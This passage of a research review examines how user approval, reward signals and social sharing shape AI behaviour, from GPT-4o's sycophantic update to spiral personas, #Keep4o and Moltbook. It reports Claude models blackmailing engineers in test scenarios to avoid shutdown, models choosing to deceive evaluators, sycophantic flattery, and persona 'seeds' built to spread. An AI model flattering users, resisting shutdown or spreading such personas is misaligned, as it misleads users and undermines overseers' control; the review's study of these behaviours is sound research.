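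OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' approval helped to select a behaviour in a deployed product. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

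OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

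Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the new version. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard test results also looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its community forum).

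This selection did not require users to share anything, because a thumbs-up goes only to OpenAI. A thumbs-up also records a reaction to one answer, which is different from the attachment some users formed to GPT-4o as a character. But the episode is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. OpenAI changed several things together, called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how much sycophancy the thumbs signal caused by itself. The company also withdrew a version that its test users had liked, so user approval alone did not determine which version stayed in use.

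### Why preference training can make models overconfident

Human raters can't read every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. If the reward model has a bias, the main model learns to write the kind of answers the bias favors.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models for a bias towards confidence. The researchers added a high or a low confidence score to the end of the same answer and compared the rewards. The reward models consistently gave the version with the high score a higher reward, even when the original data marked the answer as the worse of a pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer had a low one, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than before.

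That would push a model towards overconfidence whether or not its answers were right. But the test added numbers to the end of finished answers, so it doesn't show how reward models treat a "probably" in the middle of a sentence. How people respond to hedged answers is a separate question.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the outcome in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each model's base version, which has only learned to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version, which the developer has trained further to answer users. Both versions answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The main measure was expected calibration error:

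ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort the N answers into groups with similar confidence. For each group b, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then multiply each gap by the group's share of all answers, n_b/N, and add the results. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in 60 answers and gets 48 (80 per cent) right, and is 60 per cent confident in another 40 and gets 24 (60 per cent) right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

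The average error was 6.2 points for the base versions and 19.3 for the instruction-tuned ones. It reached 22.0 when the researchers also used the chat format, which labels text as coming from the user or the assistant. Accuracy improved by about five points over the same steps, but the models' confidence became a worse guide to whether their answers were correct. The increase in error varied widely across models. It rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points in the largest Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 in the smallest Gemma model.

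The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. Their average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher than when the same answer appeared to come from the user, depending on how the researchers asked. Instruction tuning usually combines training on example answers with training on preferences, so these figures don't show how much of the overconfidence comes from raters.

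Developers may also have a commercial reason to prefer models that always answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, plotted results from a 2025 test of short factual questions. Most leading models seldom declined to answer and made many errors, while a few declined much more often. Yona and colleagues argue that companies are often unwilling to accept the "utility tax" of declining (the loss of right answers along with wrong ones).

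Yona and colleagues illustrate this tax with a simulated model that is well calibrated but wrong a quarter of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5 per cent, it has to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because a calibrated model may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. They did not study why companies make the choices they do, so the claim that models that decline to answer do worse in the market is an inference from how models behave.

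### From popular posts to training text

Sharing could still shape models indirectly, through a social media version of the loop described earlier, in which models learn alarming content from people and pass it back. Each step would need its own evidence. Cody Buntain, a researcher at the University of Maryland, calls this loop an "unvirtuous cycle" in *How Images Reflect AI's Dark 'Spiral'*, an article from TRAILS, a research institute for trustworthy AI.

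The first link, from a post's content to its popularity, rests on the mixed evidence about human-made posts described earlier. The second is the assumption that popular posts influence training more than unpopular ones. Developers train on social media text, but a post with a million views may appear in a training set only once, just like a post that nobody read. Text that people copy would also lose much of its advantage if developers removed duplicates. None of the studies here measured whether training sets favour popular posts.

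Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the third link, from popular text to a model's behaviour, in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They gave four models extra training on Twitter posts. One set contained short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, and the other contained long posts with none. Llama 3 8B scored 57.2 per cent on difficult school science questions after training on the short, popular posts, compared with 72.1 per cent after training on the long, unpopular ones.

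When Xing and colleagues separated the effects of popularity and length, popularity lowered the science score by 16.6 points and shortness lowered it by 10.0. Shortness affected compliance with harmful requests much more than popularity did. On a personality test, a model trained on the popular set scored 75.7 out of 100 for psychopathy, compared with 39.7 for one trained on the unpopular set. The model had scored only 2.2 before this training, so even the unpopular posts had a large effect.

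The proportion of popular posts matters too. When they made up a fifth of the extra training text, the science score fell only from 72.1 to 71.2. An ordinary training set, in which popular posts are a small fraction, might show little effect. Xing and colleagues measured reasoning, safety and personality, but not whether the models wrote the kind of posts that people share.

Buntain and Maneet Mehta examined the fourth link, from the trained model to negative content, by comparing Stable Diffusion images from a collection of 14 million with the prompts that produced them. Even when prompts leaned towards joy or excitement, the dominant emotion in the images tended to be fear. Buntain suggests that negative social media content in the training data is responsible, but the comparison covered only images and prompts, so it did not test that explanation. The last link, from AI-made content back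 to sharing, depends on how people treat AI-made posts.

### When models learn from talk about AI

A more direct version of this route is through what people write about AI. Stories about machines that deceive their makers are popular, and a model trained on enough of them might learn that AIs behave this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

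Tice and colleagues then gave the models situations with two possible actions. One action was aligned, meaning what the developers would want, and the other was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown or deceiving an evaluator. Some questions came from articles, and the extra training documents covered the same situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
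|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Talk about AI affected how these models answered, but unevenly. Extra documents about bad behaviour raised the average rate of misaligned choices by only six points, from 45 to 51 per cent, and made no difference on the textbook questions. Every question had two options, so random guessing would give 50 per cent, and both averages are hard to distinguish from those of a model with no consistent tendency. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the drop from 45 to 31 per cent doesn't show that the frightening stories caused the misaligned choices.

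The effect of good examples was much larger and lasted through later training. After the same instruction tuning, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on extra bad examples also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away.

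These results support the fourth view more than the idea of a cycle driven by sharing. The extra documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text, and adding them only at the end of pretraining produced most of the benefit. A developer can therefore outweigh much public talk with a small amount of chosen text, at least in small models answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance.

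Anthropic has proposed the same explanation for why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model most likely learned such expectations from science fiction and fell back on them where safety training had left gaps. In support, they report that a Claude model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

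Anthropic's public wording was firmer. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as believing the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The name test suggests the model behaved worse outside its trained persona, but it does not show which text caused this. Nobody retrained Claude without the science fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped.

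### Selecting for honesty and calibration

If training is this powerful, developers can also use it to favour behaviour that audiences would not choose. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when tests with users looked good. If OpenAI keeps this promise, honesty will take priority over users' approval.

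For calibration, a developer can choose a reward that makes accurate confidence the best strategy. The Brier score does this by penalising the squared distance between a model's stated confidence c and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability q, its expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

The expected penalty is smallest when c equals q. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 70 per cent and 0.30 if it claims certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested several reward schemes on small models. Schemes closer to the overconfident end of the researchers' scale generally produced more overconfident models, while two schemes based on the Brier score produced a well-calibrated Qwen model. The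 method needs answers that somebody can mark right or wrong, as in mathematics. It is less useful for advice about a career or a marriage, where developers must rely more on people's preferences.

Anthropic's response to the blackmail problem is a documented case of a developer selecting for better conduct in a commercial model. The company first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations like those in the tests, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples with its preference model, which stands in for human raters, worked even less well. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

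In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AI systems acting well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the company's tests for this kind of misconduct.

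A good score on one test can still mislead a developer who selects for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The tests also covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so they provide little evidence about whether Claude's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

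## What AI-made posts and images show about sharing in practice

Much of the evidence for the four views comes from laboratory studies, from posts written by people, or from models whose output had no audience. Researchers have now also studied AI-made posts on social media, some counting reposts and others only reactions and comments. All of these counts depend on how many people the platform showed each post to, so a post may get many reposts because its readers were unusually keen to share it or just because it had an unusually large audience.

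### AI-made falsehoods on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from 2023 to early 2025 that had been corrected through Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system. They classified 6,024 of the posts as AI-generated, using a language model to check whether the corrections described them that way.

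About 60.6 per cent of the AI posts were negative, compared with 72.3 per cent of the other posts, and 18.7 per cent were about entertainment, compared with 9.9 per cent. Yet the AI posts received 15.9 per cent more reposts after the researchers controlled for tone, topic, type of media, the author's following and several other features. In the same analysis, negative posts received 26.5 per cent more reposts than neutral ones.

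Both results can hold because each estimate holds the other factor constant. Suppose a neutral post made without AI gets 100 reposts. By Drolsbach and colleagues' estimates, a negative one would get 126.5 and a positive one about 114.5. If AI had no effect of its own, the mix of tones in each group would give posts made without AI an average of about 121 reposts and AI posts about 118. The AI posts' calmer tone therefore reduces their reposts by about 2 per cent, far less than their separate 16 per cent advantage.

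After the same controls, AI posts had 12.3 per cent more views than other falsehoods, and negative posts had 9.7 per cent fewer than neutral ones. Dividing reposts by views gives AI posts only about 3 per cent more reposts per view than other falsehoods, but negative posts about 40 per cent more than neutral ones. This calculation is rough, partly because reposts bring in views, but it suggests that AI posts were reposted more mainly because more people saw them, whereas negativity made people much more likely to repost what they saw.

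Drolsbach and colleagues suggest that the AI posts may have succeeded because of their emotional appeal, realism and novelty. Realism seems the least likely reason, because 76.8 per cent of the AI posts had low believability, compared with 61.5 per cent of the non-AI posts, and posts with low believability got more reposts than moderately believable ones. People may have shared absurd fakes as jokes. But the model that rated believability had been told that every post was misleading. The study also classed a convincing AI image as non-AI misinformation if its correction did not mention AI, so the AI group may contain too many obvious fakes.

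A more basic limit is that the sample contains no accurate posts, so it can't show whether a true AI-written summary spreads better or worse than a false one, or than a true summary by a person. It also leaves out most falsehoods that nobody flagged. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that people had asked X's chatbot, Grok, about, and found that 84.4 per cent had no Community Note of any kind. In a similar set of posts, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that those with more replies were more likely to receive a note that other users rated helpful, which is the kind Drolsbach and colleagues required. If people flag AI fakes only once they are popular, but flag other falsehoods sooner, the sample will make AI fakes look more viral than they are.

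### Grok's replies in public threads

Grok's replies on X are a sample that nobody picked for being false or popular. Anyone on X can tag the chatbot in a thread, and its answer appears there for others to read and repost. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 of these answers from Grok's first three months in X's threads. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Most people were asking for information or checking a claim, usually well down an existing thread, which may explain why few others saw the answers.

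*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between Grok's replies and people's replies in the same threads. It uses about 1.1 million posts, leaving out the post that started each thread. Grok's replies received 8.3 per cent fewer likes and 37.5 per cent fewer replies than people's. Reposts differed much less, averaging 3.74 for Grok and 4.00 for people, with overlapping margins of error.

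Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity put it at a disadvantage. If tone were the main reason, we might expect it to lower reposts as much as replies. A simpler possible explanation for the gap in replies is that arguing with a chatbot seldom wins respect or changes its mind, as arguing with a person can. The researchers did not test these explanations against each other, but their figures show that a study counting only engagement could report a large disadvantage for AI even where there was little or none in sharing.

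### AI-assisted writing on LinkedIn

On LinkedIn, many people use AI to write or edit posts under their own names. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, collected 995,629 posts of at least 50 words. The AI detector EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The researchers compared posts by the same author so that famous authors who used AI would not distort the result.

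Each rise of 0.1 in the AI score was associated with 1.5 per cent more engagement (reactions and comments). Scores varied by only about 0.13 around their average, so a typical difference between two posts would correspond to about 2 per cent more engagement. Post length accounted for about 60 per cent of the association, and having fewer links for another 34 per cent. Together with tone, formatting and requests for engagement, these features explained 92 per cent of it. The results therefore give little sign that readers liked AI wording for its own sake.

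On LinkedIn, completely positive posts had about 35 per cent more engagement than posts with an even balance of positive and negative tone. AI-assisted posts were very slightly less positive than the same author's other posts, so tone did not help them.

Some people commented to get something in return. One author, for example, offered to send something to anyone who commented with a particular word. Posts that asked for comments received about 60 per cent more of them, but only 8 per cent more reactions. AI-assisted posts asked for comments a little more often, but this explained much less of their success than their length did.

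Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Authors who began using noticeably more AI got 5.6 per cent more engagement per post and posted 10.7 per cent more often, while those who cut back got 6.4 per cent less engagement. AI may not have caused the gains, because someone who wants to become popular on LinkedIn may start using AI and change other habits at the same time.

The dataset contained no share counts, so it can't show whether people passed the posts on. It also relies on a detector that makes mistakes. The detector gave LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT existed an average score of 0.39, not far below the 0.50 for recent posts, and put 6.6 per cent of the old posts in its most AI-like class. It may therefore partly be measuring a polished style that people also use without AI.

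### Cabins, cakes and a crab

On Facebook, the AI images that drew very large audiences in 2023 and early 2024 were mostly pleasant or touching. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. At least 43 of the Pages posted houses or cabins, 25 posted children, 17 posted wood carvings and 10 posted Jesus. One picture of a kitchen was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in one quarter, with 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions.

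Many captions asked for sympathy or praise. Pictures of old people, amputees and babies were often captioned "No one ever blessed me", and pictures of people beside a carving or drawing had captions claiming that they had made it by hand. Posts in which someone showed off their first cake and asked for ratings drew more than a million interactions in about three months. A picture of Jesus as a crab, captioned "Made it with my own hands!", drew 209,000 interactions.

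These posts fit the idea that people respond to social and emotional content, but not the idea that alarming content does best. Many commenters congratulated the invented bakers and artists, apparently believing they were real. Congratulating a lonely-looking child is also a kind act that others can see, so people may have commented because they wanted to be kind or to look kind, as well as because the post caught their eye.

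It is hard to say how much of this success came from the images. DiResta and Goldstein did not compare them with similar photographs. They also found some of the Pages by searching for repeated captions, so such captions look more common than they were. Some Pages had stolen accounts or suspicious jumps in followers. Facebook was also recommending more posts from Pages that users didn't follow, which rose from 8 per cent of what people saw in their feeds in mid-2021 to 24 per cent in the third quarter of 2023.

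In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues analysed 239,526 Instagram images about the 2024 American presidential election. AI images received fewer likes and comments than other images, and memes received more. AI-made memes did better than those two effects combined would predict. But this extra engagement may only have offset the lower engagement AI images usually received, so the result doesn't show that AI memes did better than ordinary ones. The study did not count shares.

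The researchers also used software to read facial expressions, and it rated AI-made faces as happier and less angry than photographed ones. Image generators may tend to draw cheerful people, or users may have picked the cheerful pictures. The software was trained on real faces, so it may also misread generated ones. Political aims also seem to have influenced how people used AI, since Democratic-leaning users used it more in posts supporting their own side, while Republican-leaning users used it more in attacks on opponents.

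### When people know that AI made it

Many of these readers probably did not know they were looking at AI-made content. Researchers can study how knowing this affects people by showing them the same content under different labels. Any difference in their responses must then be a context bias caused by the label.

The clearest result on sharing comes from Altay and Gilardi, whose work Wu and colleagues summarise. They found that people were less willing to share news headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

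Labelling a post as AI-generated seems to reduce engagement most when the post is emotional. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer with almost 700 participants. The label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for an emotional post, compared with 27 points for an informative one. When the label said AI had only enhanced the post, the drops were about 24 and 13 points. These figures describe how people felt about the posts. Participants were also less willing to like or share labelled posts, but Sørensen does not give separate figures for that.

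Carney, Riveros and Tully found a smaller effect on a real platform, TikTok. Their working paper *Made with AI* (2024) compares responses to posts before and after TikTok began requiring creators to disclose AI content. Posts with a disclosure received about 7 per cent less engagement than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* In eight further experiments, Carney and colleagues traced the loss to viewers feeling a weaker one-sided bond with the creator, partly because they thought the creator had put in less effort. The loss was smaller when the disclosure suggested more effort.

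Other studies found that AI labels had little or no effect on engagement. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews one in which plain AI labels made people believe misleading posts less but hardly changed whether they intended to engage with them. Labels warning of harm did more to discourage sharing. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* (2026) quotes another 2025 study in which labels did not significantly change engagement. In a 105-person experiment reported in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), more detailed labels did not reduce engagement either, although this mainly shows that the added detail does no extra harm.

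These results may fit together if a label matters most when people value a post for the person behind it. Followers of a travel influencer want to share a real person's sunset, while people reading about a new product mostly want the facts. This would also explain how AI-assisted posts can do well on LinkedIn, where readers see a colleague's name and usually no label. A label also works only if people notice it. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, found labels on only about half of the AI content in the TikTok search results they checked, and some creators had hidden their disclosure in a long list of hashtags.

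An AI label is a poor guide to accuracy and doesn't always help people avoid falsehoods. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment by Teng Lin in which labels lowered trust in true science posts and raised it in false ones. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that creators have a reason not to disclose that they use AI if disclosure reduces their engagement.

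### Making more of what already worked

Much of the AI content on social media comes from people who make it in bulk and study what spreads. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) summarises research by Jiaru Tang and colleagues on video makers in China between 2023 and 2025. These makers look for videos that have gone viral, turn them into formulas, test a few examples, then mass-produce the formats that succeed and quickly drop those that fail. A typical maker could produce more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning A$2,700 to A$7,000 a month.

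*‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) describes people who take popular videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, add AI translation and narration, and post them abroad. Others use a shared template to make videos of pets performing the same motorbike dance. One entrepreneur ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers, and charged other people for effective prompts, headlines and hashtags.

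Makers who copy hits show a context bias, but they also produce more of the content that audiences and algorithms already favoured. Popular AI videos may therefore resemble older hits because makers copied those hits, even if AI adds no appeal. The makers' methods also resemble the selection of models in training, except that makers keep or discard formats instead of changing a model.

Posting more also raises the chance of a hit. Suppose every video has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a hit, whoever makes it. Somebody who posts two a week has about a 1 per cent chance of a hit that week, while somebody who posts 50 has a 22 per cent chance. Viewers would see far more hits from the second person without liking that person's videos any better. Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts specialising in automated production had posted more than 80 per cent of the content with AI imagery in their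 sample of TikTok search results.

Such videos can reach viewers without anyone reposting them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* that Kapwing, a video-editing company, opened a new TikTok account and classified 294 of the first 500 videos it received as low-quality AI content. Sharing by other users may have influenced TikTok's choices, but the account had no history, so its owner's tastes could not have produced that result.

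### How the four views fare

The earlier table of predictions paired AI outputs that differed mainly in content. None of these studies compared such pairs, but the field data can still test some broader expectations of each view.

| View | What it leads us to expect | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human content biases | Negative posts get more reposts | 26.5% more than neutral posts among falsehoods on X | Supported |
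| Human content biases | The most successful AI content is alarming | Cabins, cakes and pets drew huge audiences | Not supported |
| Human content biases | The same content does equally well whoever made it | AI labels often reduced engagement, especially with emotional posts | Mostly contradicted |
| Sharers' goals and platforms | Different platforms reward different content | Negative posts gained reposts on X, while positive posts gained reactions and comments on LinkedIn | Supported, but the measures differ |
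| Muting by AI intermediaries | AI content is calmer | AI posts on X were less often negative, and AI faces on Instagram were less angry | Partly supported |
| Muting by AI intermediaries | Calmer AI content spreads less | AI falsehoods on X got more reposts despite their calmer mix | Not supported |
| Training and market choice | Models' habits shape what people post | AI-assisted LinkedIn posts were longer and had fewer links | Plausible, but authors may have chosen these features |

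The view that sharing depends on people's goals and platforms fits the evidence best, though partly because its predictions are looser. Nobody asked people why they reposted fakes or praised AI-generated images of cakes. The contrast between X and LinkedIn could also arise because reposts of falsehoods are being compared with reactions to professional posts, rather than because the two audiences reward different things.

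People's biases toward certain kinds of content explain reposting on X better than they explain which AI content becomes popular. The results for negative posts fit the news study described earlier, in which people shared links to negative articles more often. But a cheerful video can collect more shares than a frightening one, even if each viewer is less likely to share it, because cheap production, recommendations and copying by makers can bring it many more viewers.

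The other two views have been tested less. To observe muting, researchers would have to see a text before and after a model rewrote it, and these studies recorded only the published post. None of them compared posts made with different models either, so researchers can't use them to separate a developer's choices from the prompt writer's.

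## Which AI personas and habits people have picked up and spread

Repost counts show how far a single answer or image spread, but tracking personas and habits requires other evidence, such as the prompts people copy or the words they start using.

### Spiral personas

The clearest account of people copying a persona is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez set out to study people who had become psychotic while using chatbots, and went through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit. Most of the users Lopez describes believed they had "awakened" their chatbot, but were not psychotic. These chatbots were strikingly alike. They claimed to be self-aware, wrote mystical texts about consciousness and recursion, and used the image of a spiral so often that Lopez named them spiral personas.

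Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a small number over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all seemed to begin with GPT-4o. Many users then posted on the persona's behalf on Reddit, Discord servers and their own websites. Some published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others published "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it in a new conversation or on another company's model.

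Lopez tried a few seed prompts on GPT-5, and about half of them produced a persona of the right kind. This is direct evidence that people can spread a persona by copying a prompt. But Lopez did not run ordinary prompts for comparison or count how many users had started from a seed prompt.

Some users also wrote manifestos in the hope that future models would learn from them. A small amount of text may be enough for that. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots then told users that it was a real disorder. However, a chatbot that searches the web could have found those papers without being trained on them.

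Content biases might explain part of the appeal, since a machine that longs for company is a minimally counterintuitive idea. But a commenter on Lopez's post found the texts too boring to spread on their own merits, and suggested that people posted them to help what they took to be a sentient being in trouble. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivated many users, and added that the chatbots had given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Both explanations concern what posters want to achieve, so they fit the goals view better than the content bias view.

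### One model in many conversations

Another possibility is that GPT-4o produced the same character in many separate conversations, with little copying between them. Lopez reports several signs of this. Some users were upset to find their private insights in other people's posts and suspected theft, which suggests the same ideas had come up independently. The rise in April began just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March, before the sycophantic update and before ChatGPT could remember past conversations. The phenomenon cooled in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model.

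ChatGPT has so many users that even a very rare tendency would produce many cases. Lopez estimates that people started about 15.8 billion conversations with GPT-4o between 1 April and 7 August 2025. If one in a million of those had produced a spiral persona without anyone copying anything, there would have been 15,800 cases, probably more than the number of accounts Lopez looked at. Selective reporting would make such cases look more typical than they were, since people whose chatbots stayed ordinary had nothing to report.

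An experiment on AI agents shows that models can produce this kind of language unprompted. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model write messages designed to spread an idea from one agent to another. They kept the messages that spread best, had the model revise them and repeated the process. Language about resonance, echoes and mirrors appeared in 22 per cent of the winning messages and in 23 to 29 per cent of messages that had gone through no selection, so its presence in the winning messages is not evidence that it helped them spread. Removing the mystical themes did make some messages less effective, mainly those with harmful aims, so the themes may help a little. No people took part, so the experiment cannot show whether such language appeals to human readers.

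A model can write a request to share its text without being prompted for one. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) includes a document by Qwen3-8B, a small model that researchers had trained on text in a "bliss" persona. They gave it only an unrelated opening line, of the kind that might start a news story. The model wrote about becoming "the Spiral" and included a request that readers share the text. The wording of a seed is therefore poor evidence that a person set out to spread it.

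In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that the replicator is a pattern of information and the persona is only its symptom. A persona could then seem kind, or even be kind, while belonging to a pattern that harms users as it spreads. Douglas predicts that if selection on these patterns is strong, distinct variants should appear by late 2026, perhaps with some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting on Reddit. If the personas still look much the same by then, that would be evidence against strong selection. Settling the question would require another search like Lopez's, but with a fixed definition of a case.

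### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company made the old model available again. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, published between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a friend, about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both.

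The protesters spread a hashtag and a demand but not the persona itself, which returned because OpenAI switched the model back on. Attachment explains why people want to keep a character they already know, but not why a stranger would adopt it. It can lead people to copy a character elsewhere when a company won't keep a product running. Huiqian Lai describes research by Banks on Soulmate, a companion app that closed, in which some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. Lopez's users did much the same when they moved personas from ChatGPT to other models.

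Users had motives besides attachment. Huiqian Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights, although the data show only an association. People also write protest posts for an audience, so they may have expressed more grief than they felt. Accounts averaged almost four posts each, so a few prolific users could have shifted the percentages.

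In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the company said that only 0.1 per cent of daily users still relied on it. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Even such a small share of users could sustain a hashtag campaign for weeks, since 0.1 per cent of the 190 million daily users assumed in Lopez's estimate is 190,000 people. The episode supports the view that developers and customers decide which personas exist, although customers won the model a reprieve of only about six months and OpenAI still chose when to end it.

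### Moltbook's strangest posts

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents are meant to post. It opened on 28 January 2026, and people soon shared screenshots in which its agents seemed to found a religion about crustaceans, declare humanity obsolete or invent a secret language. Such posts combine a threat with a counterintuitive idea, which content biases should make people more likely to share. People shared individual posts, but readers inferred from them what AI agents in general are like.

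The main rival explanation is that people staged the posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested this using the timing of posts from the first two weeks. Software wakes most agents on a regular schedule, but a person can prompt one at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours score 0.25, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours score 1.3. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and treated scores above 1 as signs of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure and 54.8 per cent showed signs of prompting.

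Li then looked for the first account to post each of six viral themes and found that none was clearly autonomous. But Li had usable timing scores for only four of those accounts. There is about a 51 per cent chance (0.847⁴) that four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones, so the finding adds little.

Li got a second test when a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people were running them. But over the first four days the autonomous share was 47.9 per cent, up from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown. Li says the share rose because scheduled agents didn't need reconnecting, which contradicts the test's premise that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

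Investigations that Li summarises give better evidence of staging. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher linked two of the most viral screenshots about private communication between agents to human accounts marketing AI products. Those posters had a commercial reason to make agents look uncanny.

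An agent's posts can also reflect its owner's ideas when no human types them, because owners write files that specify the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Shiyang Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied 30,076 active agents between late January and mid-June. From week to week, agents repeated themselves more, and their posts became slightly more like other agents' posts. A minority stayed unusual, and in interviews and a survey, their owners tended to value novelty and supply distinctive material. This is only an association, but it suggests that much of Moltbook's oddity depended on people.

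The agents themselves copied one another very little. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the posts up to 18 March for texts urging readers to repeat them, and found about 2,000, by some 400 authors. The most prominent example was an invitation to post in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation in all future posts. Seven bots wrote most of the posts there, and the few other agents that joined in stopped once the bots did. The crustacean religion lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, perhaps because people had become interested in its website.

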